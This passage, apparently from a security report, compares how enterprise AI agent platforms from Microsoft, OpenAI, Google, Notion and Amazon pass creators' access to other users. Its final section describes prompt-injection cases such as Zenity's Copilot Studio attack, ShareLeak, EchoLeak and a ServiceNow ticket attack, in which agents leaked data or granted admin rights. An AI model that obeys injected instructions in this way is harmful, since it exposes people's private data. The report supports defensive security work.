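Some protections are on by default. New agents require users to sign in, the security scan produces warnings automatically, and Microsoft has included protection against indirect prompt injection since 2025. These help with particular risks, but none reduces the access users get through the creator's credentials. The sign-in requirement keeps strangers out, but Ben can sign in. The injection filter checks for malicious instructions, so it doesn't block his question about the cleaning contract, which contains none.

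Maxwell-Stewart's claim that creator credentials remain the default is less convincing, because it conflicts with Microsoft's statement and Duffy's experience. He also gives no figures for how many companies leave the other controls off, and BeyondTrust sells products for managing privileged access. Microsoft suggests otherwise on one detail, stating in its documentation that many organisations automatically block connectors in the non-business group, but it gives no figures either.

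## How OpenAI, Google and Notion assign access

In Copilot Studio, the creator decides for each tool whether an agent uses her access or the user's. OpenAI offers much the same choice in its workspace agents. Google gives everyone who receives a shared agent their own copy of it, and in Notion, creators give an agent access to pages one at a time. Google's and Notion's approaches remove much of the risk in an agent like Maya's, but on both platforms colleagues can still end up working through the creator's account.

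### OpenAI workspace agents

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two kinds of account a creator can use to connect an app to an agent. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves. An agent-owned account is a single shared connection, so nobody has to sign in during a run.

An "agent-owned" connection runs as whichever account the creator signed in with, not as a separate identity belonging to the agent, as the name suggests. That account could be a service account that can read only the 12 contract files, or Maya's own account, which can read 1,200. OpenAI tells creators not to use a personal account unless they understand the risks.

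Creators don't have this choice in Slack. All of an agent's app connections must be shared there because, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. If Maya's agent uses end-user accounts, she must switch them to shared connections before it will work in Slack. If she then adds it to a channel that Ben belongs to, it can answer his question about the cleaning contract from a file he can't open, whereas in ChatGPT it would have had to use Ben's own access.

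In ChatGPT, people can run only the agents they have permission to use. In Slack, channel membership is the practical limit on who can use an agent. OpenAI advises creators whose agents use their personal accounts to choose a trusted channel with only company employees. A creator can set the agent to respond only when someone mentions it or to respond to every message. If it responds to every message, people may use the creator's access without meaning to. The agent keeps one memory for the whole channel in Slack, but a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT.

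A creator can keep an agent private, invite specific people or groups, share a link that works for anyone in the organisation, or list the agent in the company's directory. If Maya shares her agent with a group, everyone who joins the group later can also use the agent and, through it, any account she has connected. Colleagues with editing rights can change what the agent does with Maya's account by rewriting its instructions and publishing a new version.

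### Who may lend an account

Workspace agents were off by default in Enterprise workspaces at launch. An administrator who turns them on can decide separately who may run agents, build them, publish them and publish them with agent-owned connections. OpenAI warns that the permission to publish with such connections may let anyone who can use an agent reach data or take actions "as the creator". It advises administrators to give this permission only to people who understand the risk, to limit each agent's audience and to avoid sensitive apps.

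A company could use this permission to let only a few trained people lend accounts. That is harder with Microsoft's block, which applies to whole environments. But the permission covers service accounts as well as personal ones, so an administrator who withholds it to stop Maya from lending her own account also stops her from publishing the agent with a service account, which would be safer.

OpenAI explains that turning a permission off in one role doesn't remove it from someone whose other role grants it. If an administrator turns the permission off for the sales team, a salesperson who also belongs to a pilot group might still have it. It is also unclear whether the permission covers sharing by link. OpenAI describes publishing as listing an agent in the directory and treats sharing by link as a separate option, so a creator without the permission may still be able to send colleagues a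 link to an agent that uses her account.

### Approvals and constraints in OpenAI's agents

By default, a workspace agent asks the user for approval before it sends, edits, posts or deletes anything through an app. The creator can change this to "Never ask" or choose different settings for particular actions. Administrators can set approval rules for apps in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI notes that workspace agents follow the creator's settings instead.

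Approval requests therefore go to the user. If Ben asks an agent connected through Maya's account to change a price list, Ben gets the approval request. He may notice that the model has misinterpreted his instruction or is about to do something he didn't ask for. But the approval request doesn't stop him from making a change that Maya wouldn't have allowed.

Action constraints can help with that because they limit what the agent can do in an app, no matter who is using the agent. The creator describes a restriction in plain language, ChatGPT generates a rule from it, and the creator reviews the rule before adding it. OpenAI's examples are an agent that can send email only to addresses at one company and an agent that can read only one Google document. OpenAI says administrators can set similar limits for the entire workspace.

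These constraints apply to the agent's requests and don't filter the data that an app returns. In OpenAI's example, a creator stops the agent from searching email for "confidential", but a different, permitted search can still return an email that contains the word. Constraints should therefore work best when the request identifies its target, such as a recipient or a document. If Maya could limit her agent to reading the 12 contract files by name, it would lose access to the other 1,188, provided she also turned off any search action that could return text from them. A rule against searching for "salary" would be much less effective because other searches could still return files that contain the word.

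OpenAI has since added products in which an administrator sets up the connections. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* describe two, released on 29 September 2026. Team tasks are recurring jobs that colleagues maintain together, and @ChatGPT is an assistant that people can message in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Both can reach whatever the connected account can reach, and everyone in a shared conversation sees the replies. Creators like Maya no longer make the decision, but the choice of account matters more because an administrator who connected her own could give colleagues far more access than Maya had.

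### Google Workspace Studio

People build flows in Google Workspace Studio. A flow has a starter, such as an incoming email or a scheduled time, followed by a series of steps. Some steps can use Gemini, Google's language model.

Google has described a flow's access in two ways that seem to conflict. In its help pages, Google tells administrators that, by default, a new flow has the same access to data as its creator, so it can read, change and share that person's files and mail. Quinney (2026), a product manager at Google, writes in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* that Studio avoids running a flow with its owner's full credentials. According to Quinney, Studio creates a separate OAuth client ID for the flow, which identifies the software making a request, and gives it only the scopes its steps need, so a flow built to send email can't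 open files in Google Drive.

Both descriptions can be true because a flow can do only what both its scopes and its owner's permissions allow. The client ID gives the flow a narrower version of the creator's credentials, whereas an agent account in Microsoft's Entra has permissions of its own. Quinney acknowledges that an attacker who took over a flow with Gmail access could still reach the owner's whole mailbox.

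How much narrower the access is depends on the steps. Google lists the scopes for each one:

- A step that creates a task gets access to tasks and nothing else.
- A step that sends an email can also read the mailbox.
- A step that adds a row to a spreadsheet can also read everything in Drive.
- The steps that use Gemini, including those that only summarise text or extract details from it, get scopes for all of Drive, Docs and Sheets, and for searching across the company's Google data.

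If Maya's company kept its files in Drive and she built her contract assistant as a flow with one Gemini step, the flow couldn't reach her mailbox unless another step needed it. But its scopes would still cover all 1,200 files, because they limit access by service and can't single out the 12 contract files.

Administrators have some finer controls. They can stop Gemini steps from searching Workspace content, although Google notes that this also stops those steps from automatically using data from the flow's starter. They can also write a rule that keeps Gemini away from Drive files with a particular label, such as "Financial". This could protect sensitive files even in a flow with access to all of Drive, but only if someone has labelled them.

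### How far Google's new controls have reached

Quinney also describes a dashboard where administrators can pause flows or remove a single scope from one, for example taking away Drive access but leaving Gmail. Almost three months later, in mid-November 2026, Google still said the dashboard showed only new flows built by approved testers, and existing flows would keep working as before. Most companies therefore can't yet rely on it to find and restrict their employees' flows.

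It is less clear how many flows have their own client IDs. In its list of scopes, Google describes the narrower access as standard and doesn't mention testers. But it tells administrators who restrict access by device or network to exempt the "core Workspace Studio Client ID", which suggests that flows still share at least one identifier. Google is probably giving customers separate IDs gradually, so a flow from early 2026 may not have one.

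Google also offers work agents, which are separate from flows and have broader defaults. According to Google, they can request access to all of a company's Google data unless an administrator restricts them. Administrators can limit an agent to chosen scopes or block its access to Google data completely.

### Sharing a flow

When Maya shares a flow through a link, Ben receives his own copy. Google's *Allow people to share flows in Workspace Studio* explains that the copy includes the text she typed, the email addresses she entered and links to files in Drive. It adds that sharing doesn't change who can open those files. Ben's copy should therefore run with Ben's access and fail on the same questions as an agent that used his credentials. The setup might still show him, for example, a supplier's address or a remark about prices in Maya's instructions. Administrators can turn sharing off.

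Colleagues can sometimes use the creator's access without a copy, though. Studio has a starter for incoming email, Gemini steps that can search Drive and a step that sends a reply. If Maya combined them to answer questions about contracts, Ben could email her and get an answer from a file he can't open. Anyone else who knew her address could try the same.

Administrators can require approval before a flow sends data outside the company. According to Quinney, the request goes to the flow's owner, so Maya would decide whether an outsider gets an answer based on her files. This is better than asking the user, because the owner knows what she meant to share. But the setting is meant for outside recipients, so a reply to Ben would probably go out without her approval. An administrator could cover his case with a data loss prevention rule, which can block a step or require confirmation depending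 on what data the flow used and who will see the result.

Administrators can also choose whether a flow's actions appear under the flow's name or its owner's. If the reply appeared under the flow's name, Ben could tell that Maya hadn't written it.

The strictest option is to deny flows access to Workspace data by default, across the company or in one department. Google warns that this would stop most flows from running.

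### Notion's Custom Agents

Notion Agent, Notion's personal assistant, acts as the person using it and can access only what that person can access. Teams can also build and share Custom Agents. According to Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*, a Custom Agent inherits no permissions from its creator or its users. It starts without access to the workspace's pages. The creator adds pages and databases individually and chooses whether the agent may view, comment on or edit each one.

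If Maya's files were Notion pages, she could give her agent access to only the 12 it needs. The agent couldn't open the others even if someone manipulated it, and it could still answer Ben's question about the cleaning contract.

Notion designed Custom Agents to share information in this way and gives the example of an agent called BudgetBot. A finance team gives BudgetBot access to private pages, including budget templates, approval workflows and departmental spending guidelines, and lets the heads of other departments chat with it. The department heads can't open the finance team's pages, but they can ask BudgetBot about them and get anything from a short summary to the full text.

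BudgetBot is a confused deputy by design, because adding a page to it is close to sharing that page with every department head. The team therefore has to choose pages with the agent's whole audience in mind. If the agent can edit a page, department heads can also tell it to make changes there. Notion's row permissions can limit which database rows a person sees, but they don't protect the hidden rows here, because the agent answers from every row it can access. Removing someone from a private page doesn't fully end their access if they can still ask an agent that reads it.

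The creator's own permissions limit what she can let an agent do. She can let it view only pages that she can view herself, and she needs full access to a page before she can let the agent do more than view it. However, someone who can only view a page can still pass on its contents by adding the page to an agent. The page's owner can at least see the agent in the page's share menu and remove it there, even without access to the agent.

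For convenience, creators can also let an agent view everything that is open to the whole workspace, instead of granting access page by page. They must first accept a warning.

### Connections outside Notion

Notion's claim that agents inherit nothing is true for Notion pages but not for many outside services. Agents can reach these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Such a connection uses the credentials of the person who set it up, according to Notion's *MCP connections for Custom Agents*. Anyone who can chat with the agent can use its connected tools, including those that change data, even without their own access to the service.

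Notion supports connections to Ramp, a service companies use to manage spending. If a member of the finance team connected BudgetBot to Ramp through her own account, the department heads could look up anything the enabled tools could retrieve with her access. BudgetBot would then use its own permissions for Notion pages and its creator's credentials for Ramp, and the people asking it questions might not notice the difference.

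Keenan and Brackett acknowledge in *How we built security into Custom Agents* that creators can't limit an MCP connection to particular pages or records. Creators can only choose which of its tools to enable and which need approval. This is one reason Notion built its own connection to Slack, which lets creators select individual channels.

Keenan and Brackett, who both work at Notion, also describe early tests by the company's own employees. The product encouraged people to give agents too much access, and several times agents with broad permission to write in Slack posted in the company-wide channel, which had hundreds of members. Notion responded by adding a permission that lets an agent reply only in threads where someone has triggered it. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about ease of use applies here, since even employees of the company that built the tool picked broad access when it was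 the easy choice, and they stopped needing it once Notion offered a narrower option that still did the job.

Notion restricts external connections more than the low-code tools that Bargury described in 2022. Each connection belongs to one agent, so its creator can't pass it to colleagues to use elsewhere. This prevents what happened with Jane's database. Only the person who signed in to the connection can turn its tools on or off. By default, agents also ask for confirmation before they use an external tool that changes data.

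As with OpenAI's agents, the user who confirms an action may not have access of their own. For example, a department head could approve a change in Ramp that BudgetBot then makes through the finance employee's account. Keenan and Brackett write that an agent must get confirmation from one of its owners when it does something risky during a run. They may be describing a separate check for suspicious behaviour, because Notion says ordinary users can approve write actions.

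The default also depends on how a tool is labelled. Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections* explains that agents request confirmation for every tool that isn't read-only. It adds that outside servers can label their own tools, and that Notion doesn't verify the labels on servers that customers add. A tool wrongly labelled read-only could probably change data without anyone approving it.

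### Who can use and build Notion's agents

A creator can share a Custom Agent with individual people, groups or the entire workspace. Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* warns that people without access to an agent may still trigger it through a Slack channel it monitors. Workspace guests can't chat with agents, but Notion says their edits to a shared page can trigger one.

Duplicating an agent passes on much less access than sharing it. The copy can use only the pages that the person making it can open, and it has none of the original's connections to other services. Ben could ask Maya's agent about all 12 contracts, but his duplicate would cover only the 5 he can open himself, as would his copy of a Google flow.

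Notion lets every member create Custom Agents unless an administrator on its Enterprise plan restricts this, whereas during the beta only workspace owners could create them by default. Administrators can also disable agents, remove them from sensitive pages and limit external connections to an approved list. Nobody can add an MCP server outside Notion's standard list until an administrator allows it. None of these settings makes an external connection use each user's own credentials, so administrators can only stop people from sharing their access to a service through an agent by leaving that service off the approved list.

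### The platforms compared

In Amazon Quick, Amazon's AI assistant for business data, the credentials an action uses depend on how it starts. AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick* explains that actions people request themselves use their own credentials, while automated workflows use credentials that belong to the service. A workflow can reach anything the service's credentials allow, whoever built it. It therefore doesn't inherit its creator's access, but an employee with very little access could build a workflow that reaches more than she can.

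Approval is optional in Quick. In the web version, actions run as soon as someone requests them, and workflows run unattended unless their creator adds a review step.

The table compares the settings that matter most for permission inheritance. Notion has two rows because its agents treat Notion pages and external services differently.

| Platform | Whose access the agent uses | What sharing passes on | Default for write actions | What administrators can block |
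|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | The creator's or the user's, for each tool | The creator's access, through any tool that uses it | The model chooses when to run a tool | Creator credentials in an environment; connectors |
| OpenAI workspace agents | The user's or a shared account's; always a shared account's in Slack | Use of any shared account, which may be the creator's | Ask the user | Publishing with shared accounts; apps and individual actions |
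| Google Workspace Studio flows | The creator's, within the scopes that the steps need | A copy without the creator's access | Run automatically; administrators can require the owner's approval for outside recipients | Access to Workspace data; sharing; particular steps |
| Notion Custom Agents, Notion pages | The agent's own, page by page | Everything the agent can view, and edits where it has permission | Depends on the access the creator grants | Creation of agents; an agent's access to a page |
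| Notion Custom Agents, MCP connections | That of whoever set up the connection | Use of that person's account through the enabled tools | Ask the user | Any connection that isn't on the approved list |
| Amazon Quick | The user's for requested actions; the service's for automated workflows | None of the creator's access for requested actions | Run without asking | Creating, sharing or using each connector |

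## After publication: sharing, audit logs and departed creators

When building an agent, a creator usually decides whose credentials it will use. How much those credentials can access, and how many people can use them, may keep changing for months after she publishes the agent, even if nobody attacks or edits it.

### Microsoft's help desk agent

Microsoft opens its February 2026 post on common misconfigurations with an imagined help desk agent. A member of a support team gives the agent simple instructions and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool so it can look up customer information, then turns off sign-in because only colleagues are supposed to use it. Nobody reviews the agent, and no alert goes off. Microsoft says that agents like this are surprisingly common and that security teams are rarely alerted when someone creates one.

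Microsoft writes that this agent has "more than half" of the ten misconfigurations on its list, but doesn't specify which ones in the post. The table compares the list with Microsoft's description of the agent.

| Misconfiguration | Does the help desk agent have it? |
|---|---|
| Shared with the whole organisation or broad groups | Probably |
| No sign-in required | Yes |
| Direct web requests with risky settings | No sign of it |
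| Able to email data out of the company | No sign of it |
| Dormant agent, connection or action | No sign of it |
| Creator's credentials | Almost certainly |
| Passwords or keys written into the agent | No sign of it |
| MCP tools | Yes |
| Generative orchestration without instructions | No |
| No active owner | No sign of it |

An agent without sign-in almost certainly uses its creator's credentials. It can't identify the person asking, so it can't query the database as that person and has to use a credential that its creator supplied.

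That makes four, but "more than half" of ten means at least six. Microsoft may be counting problems that such an agent tends to develop later, when people stop using it or its creator leaves.

The ten also differ widely in severity. Having an MCP tool is hardly a fault in itself, and Microsoft includes it mainly because people copy these tools between agents and forget to remove them. The serious problem with the help desk agent is that it requires no sign-in and uses its creator's credentials, so anyone with the link can query customer records with a support employee's access. Microsoft says it sees all ten in real companies but doesn't say how often. It supplies search queries for its Defender security product, and the query for agents without sign-in finds the help desk agent.

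### The audience grows

Suppose Maya shares her contracts agent with Ben and four others in facilities. They find it useful, so she shares it with the whole department and, a few months later, the company. Ben could already read 200 of her 1,200 files. A temporary worker who joins in the summer may not be able to read any of them, so his escalation would cover all 1,200.

Microsoft says people share agents broadly because it is quick and easy. It warns that users who don't know what an agent is for may trigger sensitive actions by accident, and that an attacker with very little access could use the agent to gain more.

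The audience can also grow without Maya doing anything. In ChatGPT, new members of a group automatically get access to the group's agents. Members who leave lose that access, but according to OpenAI they keep any access they have from another source, such as a personal invitation or a second group. To remove Ben's access completely, Maya would have to check every way he could have received it.

### Removing someone from a document

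Companies normally end a person's access to a document by removing them from it. In Notion, as with BudgetBot, this may not work if the person can still ask an agent that reads the page, because Notion checks the agent's permission, which hasn't changed. Notion's two remedies are to remove the agent's access to the page or the person's access to the agent. The second may not be enough if the agent also answers in a Slack channel that the person belongs to.

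The same thing happens with an agent that uses its creator's credentials. Ben can open 5 of the 12 contract files. If the company revokes his access to all 5, the agent will still answer his questions from them, because the document store checks Maya's permissions. His escalation, the number of files that the agent can reach but he isn't allowed to read, rises from 1,000 to 1,005.

This is easier to notice in Notion, where the agent appears in the page's share menu. In Maya's document store, the list of people who can open a contract includes Maya but doesn't show that an agent is using her account, so whoever removes Ben will probably think he no longer has access.

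An agent that uses the user's credentials doesn't have this problem, because the store will refuse Ben's next request. The exception is information the agent already holds. For example, OpenAI lets creators upload up to 10 GB of files to an agent, and removing Ben's access to an original file wouldn't affect the agent's copy.

### The creator gains new permissions

A token identifies Maya's account but doesn't list the files she could open when she signed in, so the store looks up her current permissions at every request. If she is promoted and gains access to 800 more files, the agent can reach 2,000. Ben's escalation also grows by 800, unless he is allowed to read some of the new files himself.

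By default, Google's flows also follow their creator's permissions, but only in the services that the flow's scopes cover. When a flow's owner gains access to a new Drive folder, the flow does too if its scopes cover all of Drive, but not if they cover only tasks.

When a creator's promotion expands an agent's access, the change is hard to catch because nobody has edited the agent. Microsoft logs changes to a Copilot Studio agent's name, sign-in settings, sharing and components, but a promotion changes none of them. A security team that reviews agents only after edits would miss the added access. It would be better to review agents when their creator changes jobs, but the person handling the promotion may not know that the creator has built any.

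A Notion agent's access to pages doesn't follow its creator's, and other editors can expand it. According to Notion, anyone who can edit an agent can add pages that they can view themselves. After a year of edits by several people in finance, BudgetBot could have access to a combination of pages that no single editor has access to.

### The agent falls out of use

People often stop using an agent without deleting it. Microsoft says that a published agent can still be called after people stop using it, and that a forgotten action with the creator's credentials may still work. Its search query for dormant agents returns published agents that have not been used for 30 days. Microsoft also says attackers frequently target forgotten agents, though it doesn't describe any cases. Fewer people will query an unused agent by accident, but nobody is likely to notice if someone starts using it again.

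A search for inactive agents will probably miss those that run on a schedule. If Maya's team stops reading the results of her nightly contract check, the agent will still run every night and appear active.

The platforms mostly leave it to people to find unused agents. Microsoft tells administrators to look through the Power Platform inventory, restrict any agent that seems abandoned, and quarantine it if necessary while they decide whether to delete it. Notion's agent directory shows when each agent was last active, and OpenAI shows how many people have used an agent and how often it has run. Google's *Workspace Studio log events* lists the reasons a flow can turn off, including repeated failed runs, but disuse isn't among them.

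All of this depends on having a complete list of agents. *Gaps, Limitations & Roadmap* (2026), an unofficial guide to Microsoft's AI security products, reports that three other Microsoft portals showed different counts of a company's agents, and that Microsoft had acknowledged the problem.

### The creator leaves

Notion and Microsoft handle ownerless agents in opposite ways. According to Notion's sharing and permissions guide, an agent stops running after seven days without an owner. Administrators can view and reassign the agents of people who have recently left. The time limit shuts down forgotten agents, but also useful ones that nobody claims in time.

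Microsoft acknowledges that an ownerless agent in Copilot Studio may continue to run, talk to users and read data. The inventory shows which agents lack an owner, and administrators can quarantine, reassign or delete them. Until an administrator does so, the agent stays as its creator left it.

Google's approach is closer to Notion's. Google lists deletion of the owner's account as one reason for a flow to turn off. If an administrator turns Studio off for someone, that person's active flows stop immediately. It is less clear what happens to an OpenAI workspace agent when its owner leaves. Colleagues with editing rights can keep publishing new versions, but they can't transfer ownership, and some connected accounts remain tied to the owner.

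What an ownerless agent can still reach depends on its connections. If Maya's company closes her account, the document store should stop accepting tokens issued in her name, and the agent's document tool will fail. An API key keeps working until someone revokes it. A connection to an outside service where Maya had a separate account may also keep working, because the people who closed her main account may not know about it.

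An administrator who wants to keep a Copilot Studio agent can assign it a new owner through Microsoft's API. The old owner then loses access to the agent. According to Microsoft, a new owner with permission to view transcripts can read all the agent's existing ones. Colleagues who asked the agent about sensitive matters may not have expected the new owner to read those conversations.

Administrators can also reassign agents in bulk to the previous owner's manager. Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* describes this as an on-demand action, so it doesn't happen automatically when people leave. Pentyala (2026), in *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules*, adds that the reassignment rule covers only agents from Agent Builder, a Microsoft tool for making customised versions of its 365 Copilot assistant. It doesn't cover Copilot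 Studio agents like Maya's.

Managers are an obvious choice for new owner, but they often have wider access than the people who work for them. If Maya's manager took over her agent and reconnected the document tool with their own account, Ben might be able to open more documents through it than he could before Maya left.

Creators who change jobs within the company are easier to miss than those who leave. Microsoft recognises that an agent can be left without proper management when its owner changes roles. But its query for ownerless agents looks for owners with disabled accounts, and Maya's account would still be active if she moved to marketing. Notion's seven-day limit and Google's rule about deleted accounts wouldn't apply to her either. Her agent would keep running with whatever access she kept from her old job.

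### What the audit log records

When Ben uses an agent that runs on Maya's credentials, the document store's log names only Maya. Copilot Studio keeps a separate record of Ben's use of the agent. According to Microsoft, this record contains the time and identifiers for the user, the agent and the conversation, but not what Ben asked.

To find out who caused the store's entry, an investigator has to match the two records. This is easy enough if only Ben was using the agent at the time, but much harder if twenty people were. Microsoft's data security product can help because it tries to retrieve the text of a conversation along with links to the resources that the agent opened. This partly answers Obsidian Security's complaint that nothing connects the two records, at least where Copilot Studio has recorded the conversation.

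Copilot Studio doesn't log every use of an agent. Microsoft excludes some channels from logging, and Copilot Studio can record audit events only for users who have a Microsoft 365 licence. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) explains that using an agent without signing in produces no interaction event. If someone used the help desk agent this way, the database log would show the credential its creator supplied, and no log would name the person who asked. Datadog also found that Copilot Studio didn't always log changes to an agent's sign-in settings, although Microsoft couldn't reproduce this.

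Google also logs a flow's actions under its owner's name, in the log of whichever service the flow used, but it adds fields showing that an agent performed the action, which agent it was and whether a user approved it. Studio's own log gives each run an identifier and distinguishes tests from automatic runs. Jane's company could have used such fields to tell her app's queries from her own.

By default, people who see the results of a flow see each action under the flow's name and its owner's, according to Google's *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)*. Quinney writes that even if an administrator changes this, the audit log still records that a flow acted and on whose authority.

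These fields distinguish Maya's actions from her flow's, but they don't identify Ben. If he emailed her and a flow replied with information from one of her files, the log would show Maya as the actor, and an investigator would have to find Ben through the message that started the run. The fields are also missing for older flows. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced in August that only newly created flows would have them at first, and that existing flows would get them later, without specifying a date.

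OpenAI's logs cover more of what happens inside the agent. Administrators can see every agent's full configuration, a log of every change to it and a trace of every run. The logs also record each call to a connected app and how the agent obtained its authorisation. Elastic, which makes log-search software, says each event includes the user or agent that acted. An administrator should therefore be able to follow a SharePoint request back to a particular run, even if SharePoint shows only the creator's name.

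OpenAI offers workspace agents to Business customers as well as larger organisations, but according to its *Compliance API documentation*, only Enterprise and Edu workspaces get these logs. OpenAI also keeps them for only 30 days. If a company discovers in December that somebody used an agent to read salary files in September, it can look up the run only if it downloaded the logs within those 30 days.

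## Prompt injection: how outside text reaches the creator's access

Ben can use Maya's access because she shared her agent with him. With prompt injection, an attacker could use her access without being given the agent or having an account at the company, as long as they can put text where the agent will read it. Suppose one of the 12 contract files is a PDF that a cleaning company wrote and emailed to Maya. If someone there had hidden instructions in it, the agent would read them when a colleague asked about the cleaning contract, and might follow them using Maya's access.

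An outsider isn't allowed to read anything in the document store, so every file the agent can reach counts as escalation. That means 1,200 files if the agent uses Maya's credentials, 200 if it uses Ben's, and 12 if it has its own account that can open only the contracts. Using Ben's credentials removes the escalation when Ben makes the request, but only reduces the number of files at risk when the request comes from someone else's text.

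If an incoming email can trigger the agent, stored credentials also spare the attacker from waiting for a user to sign in.

### Willison's three conditions

The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that meets three conditions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists them as follows:

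1. The agent has access to private data.
2. It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control.
3. It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the agent creator's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a document as one sequence of text, and can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. Its responses also vary, so an agent that ignores a malicious document in testing may follow its instructions later.

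A creator's connection normally meets the first condition, because people usually connect agents to a service to reach private data. Whether it meets the other two depends on the service. A mailbox can meet all three, since strangers can write to it and the agent may be able to send mail from it. Maya's document store meets the second condition once it contains a file from a supplier. Connections to outside tools can meet it too. Notion warns that a malicious MCP server can plant instructions in its tool descriptions, which the agent reads in every chat.

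The third condition is the easiest to overlook. An agent with no tool for sending data may still leak it if the app that displays the agent's answers loads images from the web. If the attacker is the person chatting with the agent, the agent can leak the data in its reply.

An agent can meet all three conditions whether it uses the creator's credentials or the user's, though the creator's credentials often give it access to more private data.

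### Attacks on agents with stored access

Zenity, the company Bargury co-founded, gave one of the clearest demonstrations of an outsider gaining a creator's access. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent read requests in an inbox, looked up the customer's previous projects and emailed the most suitable consultant.

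*A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes a simplified copy of the agent that Zenity built to attack. Any email to the inbox triggered it. It had a file listing which employee handled each customer, and tools for retrieving records from Salesforce (a system for managing customer relationships) and sending email. It needed all of these to do its job, and together they met Willison's three conditions.

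The researchers emailed the agent and got it to reveal its knowledge sources and tools. Sharbat (2025) reports in *A Copilot Studio Story 2* that it then sent them the entire employee file and dozens of full customer records. Nobody at the receiving end had to click or approve anything. At the time, Copilot Studio's event triggers worked only with the creator's credentials, so the agent almost certainly read Salesforce through the creator's account. The Salesforce tool could also list every customer, although the agent needed only the one who had written in.

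Zenity tested a copy of McKinsey's agent that held little data, so the result doesn't prove that the original was vulnerable. The original may have had limits that the video didn't show, such as restrictions on whom it could email. Even so, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report sobering, despite expressing an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports.

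Microsoft rated the problem critical, issued a fix two months after Zenity reported it and paid an $8,000 bounty. The emails stopped working, apparently because Microsoft had trained or configured a filter to catch them. Sharbat expects other wordings to get through and advises creators to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. That works for an internal inbox, but a customer service inbox must accept mail from strangers. Since this agent only needed to write to colleagues, restricting its recipients would have been more practical.

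A later attack on Copilot Studio, which the security company Capsule named ShareLeak, came through a form instead of an inbox. According to CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), text submitted through a SharePoint form could trigger an agent's connected actions and send customer data to an attacker's email address. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10 and the attack as requiring no account and no action from a user. The agent therefore probably ran on stored credentials, most likely its creator's.

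Claw Times reports that Microsoft patched ShareLeak on 15 January 2026 but that the patch didn't fully prevent data leaks, whereas CISO Whisperer describes the flaw as fixed. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classes the flaw as exploited in practice, but STAR Labs lists Microsoft's assessment as "Not Exploited". The OECD classification may be based on the researchers' own tests.

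In the third case, the attacker was the agent's user. The security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, using a SharePoint file of invented customers and card numbers (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025). Customers could book a trip, look up a reservation by its number and edit it. Tenable gave the agent restrictive instructions and a lookup tool that returned one reservation at a time.

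The tool didn't check whose reservation it was returning, and the agent could use it repeatedly. When the researchers asked for several reservations, they received the card details for all of them. Tenable says this took no trickery. The researchers then used prompt injection to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. This worked because the editing tool could change the price as well as the dates and number of guests.

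Travel customers wouldn't normally have access to the company's SharePoint, so such an agent needs a stored connection, probably its creator's. But the amount of harm possible depended on the tools, which were too broad. Even with its own account, the agent would have exposed the same card numbers through the same lookup tool. Tenable recommends limiting updates to particular fields and splitting up data stores so that an agent can't reach sensitive data it doesn't need. Tenable doesn't mention a response from Microsoft. There may have been little for Microsoft to patch, because the tools worked as configured.

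### Attacks through the user's own access

EchoLeak, perhaps the best-known attack of this kind, exploited the access of the employee using the assistant, not a creator's credentials. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's ready-made assistant for mail and documents, which can read only what the employee using it can read. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer the employee's question, its answer could include confidential information in a form that reached the attacker as soon as the answer appeared. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link.

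Copilot's permission checks worked throughout, since it retrieved only what the employee was allowed to see. The employee's access determined how much an attacker could steal.

Researchers at Aim Security reported the EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a deployed AI product, which is doubtful because Willison lists similar findings against ChatGPT, Slack and other products going back to April 2023. Microsoft also found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a real victim.

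The fix didn't end such attacks on Microsoft's assistants. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes another chain of vulnerabilities, which Microsoft has since patched. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reports three more methods, collectively named ReLeak.

Notion had a similar problem in September 2025, just after it released version 3.0 with AI agents. Schneier's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* describes a demonstration in which a PDF contained hidden instructions for the agent to gather the names and revenue figures of a company's clients and send them to an outside server through its web search tool. The agent was presumably Notion's personal assistant, not a Custom Agent. If so, the attacker could get whatever its user could read, and again no creator's credentials were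 involved.

The attacker in the ServiceNow case did have an account, but it had few permissions. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform, using an account that could create support tickets but couldn't read other people's. He put instructions in a ticket from that account. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, the agent called a more powerful agent, which copied text from a restricted ticket into the attacker's. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account administrator rights and to email records out of the company.

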